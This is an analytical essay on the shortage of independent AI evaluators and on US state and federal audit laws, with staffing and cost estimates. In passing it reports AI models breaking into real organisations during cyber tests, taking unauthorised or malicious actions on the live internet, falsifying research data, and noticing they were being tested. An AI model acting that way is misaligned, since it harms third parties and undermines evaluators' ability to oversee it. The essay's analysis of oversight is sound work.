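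A sole evaluator can also repeat a mistake at several labs. In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the incidents occurred among 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April, and that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test systems connected to the internet. Anthropic checked its runs only after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A few days after Anthropic's disclosure, a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for a similar break-in by Muse Spark, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Both labs had a reason to share the blame, but if their accounts are right, Irregular's errors affected two competitors, and neither noticed for some time.

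Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. A second evaluator with a separate test system might have let some of the work continue, but it would not necessarily have been safer. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The cause was different, because UK AISI had given the model internet access on purpose.

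Errors in an evaluator's method are harder to notice than a break-in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model posed meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts let Astra run up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of a browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also broke the security of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. "Hardened" may mean something different in the two sets of tests, but OpenAI's Critical level partly concerns attacks on hardened systems, so a reader who had only Irregular's results could reasonably have concluded that Astra fell short of it. OpenAI's test produced the more alarming result and OpenAI published it, but readers can't count on both happening every time.

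Relying on one evaluator also means depending on its relationship with each lab. Apollo Research could not read Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. If a lab restricts a sole evaluator in this way, no one else can fill the gap. METR's relationships are particularly important because it has many roles. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of the July and August incidents. METR was already testing Anthropic's models and reviewing its risk reports, and it later placed staff inside the company. A serious quarrel between the two would put all of this work at risk.

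### METR's two security incidents

One break-in at an organisation that works for several labs could expose secrets from all of them. METR (2026) describes two attacks that it regards as near-misses.

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server was on the internet behind a login page, but a flaw in the AI-written software silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its access key, and got it. METR took three weeks to notice the theft, partly because large tests routinely produce heavy use and strange error messages. The credits were also free, so no bill or spending limit drew attention to it. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or other sensitive material.

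The second attack, in May, was more deliberate. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and tried to trick staff into revealing theirs. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. A bug made unpublished data readable, including some sensitive model output that should not have been in the database. The attackers probed this route into the database in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported it.

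METR investigated both incidents with outside security consultants and believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

METR's response to the May attack shows another drawback of relying on it. It switched off nearly all its public-facing services and its staff's access to sensitive data until it understood how far the attack had gone. It could presumably do little work on unreleased models in the meantime, so a lab with a launch that week would have needed another evaluator.

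Sharing an unreleased model with more evaluators raises the chance that at least one of them is breached. If each evaluator independently has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year, a lab that uses four faces a 19% annual chance of at least one break-in (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). But a break-in at one evaluator would not stop all outside testing. A lab can limit the added risk by giving each evaluator only what its test requires. SecureBio, for example, doesn't need to know how a lab monitors its internal agents.

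### Five ways to share the work

In the earlier queueing example, an evaluator with eight teams of four people could serve seven launches a month with a mean wait of about a day. The table gives rough estimates of how many people each arrangement would need beyond those 32. The calculations follow.

| Arrangement | Extra people | Guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by specialism, three fields | 16 | Testers working outside their expertise | Each field still has one evaluator |
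| Two evaluators on every test | 32 | Errors of method | Evaluators may share blind spots |
| Two evaluators on a quarter of tests | 12 | Errors of method, in the tests repeated | Most tests go unchecked |
| A lead with a named substitute | 2 | A lead that is busy, hacked or out of favour | Does little while the lead is working normally |
| Yearly rotation | 1 to 2 | Evaluators growing too close to a lab | Still one evaluator at a time |
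| Assignment by a third party | 3 | Labs choosing lenient evaluators | Needs several suitable evaluators |

Dividing evaluations by specialism is roughly what labs do now. If a third of the requests go to each of three fields and nobody can work outside their own, each field needs four teams to keep the mean wait under a day, for a total of 12 teams instead of eight. Much of this increase is unavoidable, because a virologist can't judge a cyberattack. But this arrangement creates sole evaluators, so a lab that wants protection against losing one has to combine it with another approach.

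Repeating every test would double the staff, but a second evaluator could repeat a quarter of them with only three teams and a mean wait of just under two days. The tests of Astra show what a second evaluator can add. In a simulated research task, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a large apparent improvement on Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. OpenAI planted vulnerable systems in its own hacking test of Astra and saw no attacks on them. But UK AISI ran a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. When the instructions ruled it out more clearly, Astra did so in 2 of 500.

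The three organisations tested different situations, so their results don't contradict each other. But a reader who had seen only one result would have had a very different impression of the model. Repeating a test exactly can reveal a software bug or a scoring error, whereas a second evaluator that designs its own test may find behaviour the first never looked for. A sensible compromise would be for both evaluators to run a few common tasks and spend the rest of their time on their own tests.

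Even two good evaluators can share a weakness. In 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. For that reason, and because it had only three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. UK AISI also saw Astra reason about whether its environment was simulated, and could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour. A third evaluator using another simulation would probably have the same problem, so one with access to records of real use inside the lab would be more helpful.

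A named substitute is much cheaper. It signs agreements with the labs in advance, keeps its software compatible with their models and rehearses by running four full tests a year. Those tests take 4 × 12 = 48 person-weeks, or about one person's working year, and another person could handle the upkeep. The rehearsals also provide a second opinion on four models. In an emergency, the substitute could divert one team from other work and complete about 17 three-week tests a year, far short of the 84 in the example. Its contract with the labs should therefore specify which launches it would test first.

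Rotation takes a little extra time because a new evaluator has to learn a lab's systems. If five labs changed evaluator every year, and each new evaluator's team of four needed an extra week for each of its first three tests, the total would be 60 person-weeks a year. That seems worthwhile to prevent an evaluator from depending on one lab's goodwill for many years. But frequent changes would make results hard to compare over time. METR's time horizons are useful largely because the same organisation has measured one model after another. Rotation would also be difficult for AI research, where there are hardly any other evaluators.

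When a third party assigns evaluators, the lab no longer decides who tests it. Third-party assignment was one of the changes in the Gujarat pollution experiment. A few people could run such a system, but it achieves nothing if only one evaluator can do the work.

The cheapest useful combination is probably a substitute for METR's work on AI research, plus a second evaluator for a quarter of launches, chosen by a third party. That would take about 17 people and cost roughly $8 million a year in pay and benefits at METR's salaries. Hiring them would be harder than funding them, since METR's entire technical staff is less than twice that size.

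### How a lab could shop for a lenient evaluator

More evaluators can make outside testing worse if labs control which results come out. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and any honest evaluator has a 70% chance of finding it. A lab that hires one evaluator gets a clean result 30% of the time. If it privately hires three and publishes whichever result it likes best, the chance that at least one is clean is

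1 − 0.7³ = 66%

If a lab has to publish reports from three evaluators, each with a 30% chance of missing a problem, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or about 3%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. The same three honest organisations can be a strong check or a way to hide a problem, depending on the rules for publication.

A lab can also use subtler methods, such as choosing an evaluator whose tests don't cover the model's weakest area, offering a narrow scope, or dropping a critical evaluator before the next launch. There is no public evidence that a lab has done this deliberately, but the changes in who tested OpenAI's models show how hard it would be to detect. UK AISI and CAISI both tested GPT-5.5's cyber abilities, but neither is listed as a tester of Astra's. METR judged whether Sol could automate AI research, but no outsider did so for Astra. The evaluators may have been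 busy, or OpenAI may have wanted UK AISI to concentrate on alignment. OpenAI gives no reason in those parts of the card.

Common minimum standards could rule out some of these options. The most valuable rule would be public registration, in which the lab and the evaluator announce their agreement and what it covers before testing starts. A lab could still end the work early, but outsiders would know and could ask why. METR's 2026 pilot, by contrast, let companies withdraw without public notice. A standard can also set a minimum period of access, as AEF-1 does, and require the lab to explain any change of evaluator.

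Reporting standards would make results easier to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked labs' reports against the disclosure standard STREAM. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Labs also differed in how they reported variants of the same SecureBio virology test.

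On that test, for example, OpenAI reported a score of 55.8% for Astra, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct answers. SecureBio reported 57.8% after leaving out the questions that the model refused. Part of the difference between the two organizations' results may come from testing slightly different versions of the model. The differences had no practical effect here because all three scores were far above 31%, OpenAI's warning level. If the scores were close to that level, a lab could determine whether its model exceeded it by choosing how to count refusals.

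OpenAI's in-house figure and SecureBio's outside figure both use SecureBio's questions, so an error in the answer key would affect both. A standard that prescribed the exact test for every evaluator would create the same weakness across the field. Standards should therefore specify what evaluators have to disclose and how much access they get, but largely let them choose the tasks.

### Government institutes as a second source

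Governments can pay for a second evaluator without asking the labs for money. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the benefits of having several parties approach the problem from different angles. It adds that a state evaluator can use national security information that others cannot see.

The same document describes a tiered method that would suit a second evaluator. Light, automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. Standard tests add manual work and take one to two weeks, while the deepest tests can take several weeks. An institute could run the light tests on every major launch and investigate further when its results differ from the main evaluator's. UK AISI acknowledged it did not know how often light tests would miss something deeper tests would find.

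UK AISI is large enough for this role. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, more than twice the cost of the ten-team evaluator budgeted earlier. By the end of that year it had tested more than 30 models. It also publishes methods that others can reuse. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research, given the chance, while working as research assistants in a simulated AI lab.

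CAISI has far less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, about a quarter of the cost of the same ten-team evaluator. CAISI has done valuable work with that money, including the ChatGPT Agent attack and a published assessment of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But it could not take over much of METR's work at short notice.

Neither institute can order a lab to hand over a model, so both depend on the labs' goodwill, as private evaluators do. One example is UK AISI's trouble with GPT-5.5's safeguards, which Transformer criticised.

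Government institutes also face political risks that a charity does not. Britain and the US both renamed their institutes in 2025 and removed the word "safety". The British government said its institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and the US Commerce Secretary presented CAISI's creation as a move away from regulation. On the day Britain announced the new name, it signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. A government that wants a lab's investment and products has a conflict of interest similar to Accenture's. In the US, a failure to pass a budget can also send federal staff home, as happened for 43 days in autumn 2025.

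Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that public institutes could themselves become a "single point of failure" if their funding fell. The table of evaluators suggests this is already a danger for tests of monitoring, for which it lists only UK AISI.

Their paper offers criteria for deciding who should design a test, though they note that designing, running and interpreting tests often overlap. They first ask who is capable, considering expertise, security clearance, access to the model and money. Then they ask which capable organisation would be fastest and independent enough, and whether a public body could verify the result if the developer had a conflict of interest.

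Under these criteria, different biology tests suit different evaluators. Testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons may require classified information and deep access to the model, so the paper assigns this work to government institutes. For studies of how much a model helps people with unclassified information, it recommends funding several outside groups and perhaps also requiring labs to develop verifiable tests. It recommends the same for cyber tests that use only a model's normal interface.

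The criteria fit METR's work on AI research less well. This work needs little classified information but extensive access to the lab, and few people have the expertise to do it. A government might therefore help most by negotiating access for a second private evaluator, a brokering role that Thurnherr and colleagues also propose. An institute could do this with a few negotiators, but it would need years to build its own team that can interpret training evidence.

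### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

A field with only a few large firms can lose one within months, as company auditing did in 2002. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms in the world when prosecutors charged it in March with destroying documents about Enron. A jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

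In a 2003 study of the audit market, the US General Accounting Office counted 1,085 public companies that left Andersen for another auditor between October 2001 and December 2002. Most went to the four remaining large firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. Only one of the departing companies with assets above $5 billion chose a smaller firm. After Andersen collapsed, the four firms audited about 78% of US public companies, and these clients accounted for 99% of all public companies' sales.

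Other firms took over Andersen's clients quickly because auditors follow common rules and have similar training, and because many of Andersen's staff moved to those firms. METR has far fewer clients, but nobody could replace it in that way because no rival keeps a similar set of long software tasks, human baselines and agreements with labs.

Concentration also made it harder to punish the remaining firms. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors settled for $456 million and a promise of reform instead of taking the firm to trial, probably influenced by the risk of being left with only three large auditors. Labs may face a similar dilemma with evaluators. Less than a month after Meta blamed Irregular for Muse Spark's break-in, OpenAI named Irregular as the only outside tester of Astra's cyber abilities. Irregular says it ran its tests without public internet access,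 and it may well have fixed the problem. But a lab that wanted to drop Irregular would have had few other evaluators to choose from.

Having several audit firms did not make auditing independent. The European Union now requires listed companies to change audit firms, usually after ten years, because long relationships can make auditors less sceptical. But some of the Big Four firms may be unable to audit a large company because they already sell it consulting services. The shortage would be worse in AI evaluation, where there are far fewer evaluators and rules on owning shares and working for competitors can exclude some of them.

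Preparing for the loss of one evaluator would cost less than building four large ones. METR could deposit encrypted copies of its private tasks and human baselines with UK AISI, for release to a substitute if METR closed or had to suspend work. Labs could agree in their contracts to let the substitute receive the relevant confidential files, which would avoid negotiating access in the week before a launch. The substitute would still lack the judgement of the people who use this material, and could acquire it only by running some of the tests itself beforehand.

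## Laws that require outside evaluation, and the supply of evaluators

Today, a lab that can't find an available evaluator can release its model anyway. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers whose models people use in the state to hire an outside auditor every year, with no exception if none is available.

In the earlier queueing example, an evaluator with six teams lost 18% of its requests when labs launched without waiting. A legal duty keeps those requests in the queue, because a developer that launches without waiting breaks the law. Developers under such a duty will also pay more, which should attract new firms. But in the first year, the extra money will mostly move experienced people from one employer to another. If recruiting takes three months and training takes nine, as assumed earlier, an evaluator has to start hiring in January 2027 to have fully productive staff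 in January 2028.

There can therefore be too few evaluators when a legal duty takes effect, even if the date is known years ahead. An evaluator that hires early pays idle staff, and loses that money if legislators postpone or repeal the duty. Once postponement or repeal is unlikely, the law should make hiring easier, as Chris Painter of METR expects.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 creates much weaker demand for evaluators than a legal requirement would, because a signatory breaks no law if it fails to find an evaluator or stops looking for one. An evaluator would be unwise to hire many people based on the accord alone.

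### Who must hire an evaluator, and from when

The table compares the accord with a law in Illinois, two in California and a bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act. The bill would use independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers.

| Text | Who must be evaluated | How often | From when | If no evaluator is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Yearly | 1 January 2028 | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
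| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Yearly | One year after enactment | Fine of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | One year after the government first licenses an IVO with free capacity | No duty before that date; afterwards, a fine of up to $1 million a day |
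| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Not applicable | Rules for auditors due by 2028 and 2029 | No penalty |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No enforceable schedule | September 2026 | No legal penalty |

Both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Act requires annual audits, which the earlier California and New York laws it is largely modelled on do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from making companies document how they manage AI risk to making them show that their processes work. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI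 Safety Law* (2026), most of the Act takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have demonstrated competence but not a licence. That competence includes experience employing or contracting with people who know about frontier model safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, so Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would presumably disqualify Goodfire from auditing Anthropic.

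The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main section, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Most of that section concerns the "frontier AI framework", a published document on how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. An auditor who checked such statements thoroughly might have to judge disputes that few accountants could, such as the one over Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version METR thought understated how fast AI research was accelerating.

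The law's text makes no exception for a developer that searched for an auditor and found none. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine, and its size depends on the severity of the violation. A developer that had tried hard to find an auditor might therefore pay a small fine or none, but it would be relying on the attorney general's leniency.

The fine is also low. At the earlier budget's $743,000 a year per evaluator, an audit taking 60 person-weeks would cost about $930,000, nearly as much as the maximum fine for a first violation. A company with more than $500 million in revenue would probably worry much more about bad publicity than about either sum.

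The text requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor from 1 January 2028 but sets no date for finishing the audit. A signed contract might therefore meet the first deadline, and the audit could follow later in the year, which would help auditors spread their work. Some demand may still come early, since Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. Trial audits in 2027 would also give new audit firms some of the experience that Illinois asks for. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the 2028 date gave the field roughly a year and a half to build expertise, and more than four months of that had passed by late November 2026.

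### California

California, by contrast, will regulate auditors before it requires anyone to hire one. Governor Newsom's office approved two bills on 9 September 2026. The enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It states that no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit.

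A developer might still want an audit as some protection against lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit done to one of its recognised standards relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

The companion law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, auditors must describe their services, standards and methods, but they do not have to pass an examination. The law also bars people from auditing a company where they held a relevant job in the previous 12 months. Like the rules on owning shares, this limits the use of former lab staff.

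Illinois developers could use California's designation as evidence that an auditor is competent. However, California's criteria may not exist until the day the Illinois duty begins, and the agency will need more time to consider applications, so the first Illinois audits will probably start before California has designated any auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go much further than either state's law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan sponsored the bill, which was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

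Its compliance audit resembles the Illinois one, except that the auditor can also access the developer's personnel and systems. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the company's framework, governance and monitoring are *adequate*, including for models that only the company's own staff use. A company that follows a weak framework perfectly could pass the compliance audit and fail the IVO's assessment.

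The bill delays the duty to hire an IVO until one year after the government first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", so companies can't be fined for failing to hire an IVO before any exist. But a single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every developer. If five developers were covered and no other capacity appeared within the year, four would be in violation, and each could owe up to $365 million a year. The compliance audit requirement has no similar delay tied to the supply of auditors.

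The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand. If it reported a shortage, the duty would still apply, though Congress could act on the report.

A better rule would take effect once licensed IVOs can together serve every covered developer, or would apply to the largest companies first. Legislators could also excuse a developer that looked for an evaluator and found none. To avoid rewarding companies that ask too late or offer terms no evaluator would accept, the law should require the developer to show when it asked, what it offered and why each evaluator declined. Those records would also let the regulator measure the shortage accurately.

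Scheduled reports would suit a small evaluator, but the bill would also create urgent work. The regulator could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. An IVO that found an earlier favourable conclusion no longer valid would have seven days to file a supplemental report. If it judged a catastrophic risk imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. An IVO with no spare staff might meet these deadlines only by taking people off another developer's assessment.

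The bill also makes it harder for evaluators to plan for the Illinois audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing of catastrophic risk, and it lists SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, the Illinois audits might never begin. Illinois also lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law once the state has designated one. An evaluator deciding today whether to hire for January 2028 can't know whether it will be working under state or federal requirements, though it can expect both to need some of the same skills.

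### How Fathom's proposal would work

Fathom, the nonprofit whose head estimated that a few dozen evaluators exist, sponsored SB 813. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a more ambitious version of the bill from June. Under that version, a state commission would have written a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for safety, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have checked whether a system went well beyond the minimum. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two standards.

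The FRONTIER Act gives a fuller picture of how an IVO system could operate:

1. **Licensing.** An applicant submits a plan that describes its tests and methods, the qualifications of its staff, any subcontractors, and how it will keep up with new technology. It also explains how it would prescribe corrections and check that a developer had made them.
2. **Criteria.** The regulator decides whether the applicant is independent of the AI industry and whether every part of its plan is adequate. The target is a level of risk mitigation at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
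3. **Choice by the developer.** Each covered developer hires an IVO from those with a licence. The IVO sends its reports to the regulator and the developer at the same time, and the developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems.
4. **Oversight of the IVO.** The regulator must revoke a licence if, for instance, the IVO misled it, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. An IVO can also lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be too risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

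The FRONTIER Act makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing. An earlier draft, described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), would have given that responsibility to the director of CAISI.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it licenses organisations to judge a developer's safeguards instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That is a good reason to prefer the IVO approach, because METR's software tasks became too easy within a few years, and a statute naming them as the official test would already be out of date.

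Licensing could also help new evaluators enter. A newcomer without METR's reputation could show a developer that the government had examined its methods. The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, which matters to a small organisation that could not pay a billion dollars in damages. It would also let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment, so a team with expertise only in biology could take part without learning to audit a whole company.

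### Objections to licensing

Labs could capture the system by influencing who gets a licence and what the rules require. SB 813 requires the state to form working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The regulator needs their knowledge, and competitors have some reason to expose each other's self-serving arguments, but all of them would benefit from cheap, undemanding audits. The groups must also include AI safety experts, which helps if the agency gives them enough time and staff to argue with the companies.

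Developers that choose their own IVO might also favour the most lenient one, as labs can already do with evaluators. The bill has some good protections against this. The regulator receives each report when the developer does, so a company can't hide a bad result, and the regulator can order another assessment to reproduce the findings. IVOs can also lose their licence, which gives them a reason to be strict that unlicensed evaluators lack.

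That threat weakens if there are only two or three IVOs, because revoking one licence could leave several developers unable to comply. Prosecutors may have felt a similar constraint with KPMG. The protection from lawsuits removes another reason to be careful, since a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The protection may be necessary to get anyone to apply, but it makes the regulator's own checks much more important.

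The regulator would need scarce experts for those checks. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state's Government Operations Agency estimated it would spend $5 million to $10 million a year under an early version of the bill, mainly to enroll auditors and collect complaints about them. Judging whether an applicant's tests can detect a model that hides its abilities requires the same people METR, UK AISI and the labs are trying to hire.

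One regulator serves every developer, so a team of perhaps ten specialists could do a lot of good. The FRONTIER Act also allows expert panels to advise on licences. Many suitable panel members will have worked for an evaluator or a lab, so the regulator would have to manage their conflicts of interest.

How strictly the regulator applies the criteria could decide whether the system starts at all. To license an applicant under the bill, the regulator must find that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of catastrophe, and METR couldn't get a robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A strict regulator might in good faith reject every applicant, and then the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. A lenient regulator would license weak IVOs, and the duty would begin early. Provisional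 licences for narrower parts of the job would be a reasonable compromise, but the bill doesn't mention them.

### How many evaluators the laws would need

The number of covered developers is uncertain, so this section uses a low figure of five, the labs from earlier sections, and a high figure of 15. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. At two models each, 30 models would mean 15 developers. This is high because some of those developers would fall below the revenue thresholds. For the IVO duty, a co-sponsor expects the FRONTIER Act to cover a "handful of companies", according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

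The staff times are assumptions. A compliance audit takes four people six weeks in the low case, six people ten weeks in the middle case, and ten people twelve weeks in the high case. IVO assessments take six full-time people per developer in the middle case, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, with three in the low case and twelve in the high case. All cases use a 48-week working year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
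|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a compliance audit | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Person-weeks per audit | 24 | 60 | 120 |
| **Full-time staff for compliance audits** | **2.5** | **12.5** | **37.5** |
| Developers that need an IVO | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Full-time staff per developer | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| **Full-time staff for IVO assessments** | **15** | **36** | **96** |

The Illinois law requires only the compliance audits, which amount to about 3 to 38 full-time jobs. The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of work, or about 18 to 134 jobs. The estimate assumes that one compliance audit would satisfy both laws if both applied. It leaves out the external evaluation rules in the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which could add to the total.

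In the middle case, compliance audits would occupy 12 or 13 people on average over the year, but 50 at once if all ten developers wanted their audits in the same 12 weeks. A regulator could easily avoid this peak by assigning each developer a different month.

Demand could also grow quickly. If 200 models in 2030 came from 40 developers that all met the revenue threshold, mid-length compliance audits would occupy 50 people all year.

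### What accounting firms could do

Accounting and consulting firms could supply most of the staff for compliance audits. Checking whether a company ran its promised tests on schedule, whether the right executive approved the release, and whether a safeguard is switched on is ordinary audit work. An auditor who knew no biology could have found the gap in Anthropic's bioweapons filters by checking whether they were switched on.

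California has made it easy for accounting firms to enter the AI audit market. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards require competence, so a firm without AI specialists shouldn't accept an audit that needs them.

If a quarter of the work in compliance audits needs specialists in frontier AI, the middle case requires about three of them, which the field could probably spare. Demand from Illinois alone is unlikely to exhaust the supply of technical evaluators if accounting firms do the rest of the work and most auditors treat the ban on misleading statements as a minor part of the audit.

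IVO assessments, by contrast, would require skills that METR has struggled to hire, such as judging whether a monitoring system could catch an agent trying to evade it, or whether a survey of 16 employees supports a claim about automated research. The middle case needs 36 people for this work, compared with METR's 27 technical staff. Six of the 36 could be the METR staff already doing similar work at Anthropic, if METR got a licence. Most of the others would have to be newly trained or moved from evaluators' existing research.

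Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, as the California committee describes it, would require less work. Evaluators would review each developer's latest risk report and publish their opinion of it, with access to the unredacted report and the most capable models. But the duty would begin within six months of enactment, half the time that the earlier example allowed for recruiting and training someone new.

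An accounting firm could also hold an IVO licence and subcontract the technical work. Its managers and lawyers would take over contracts, scheduling and records, leaving the specialists more time for evaluation. But several firms might name the same specialists in their applications. If three IVOs all rely on SecureBio for biology, the country has three licences but only one biology team. The yearly report on the market should therefore count both the licences and the people available to evaluate each kind of risk.
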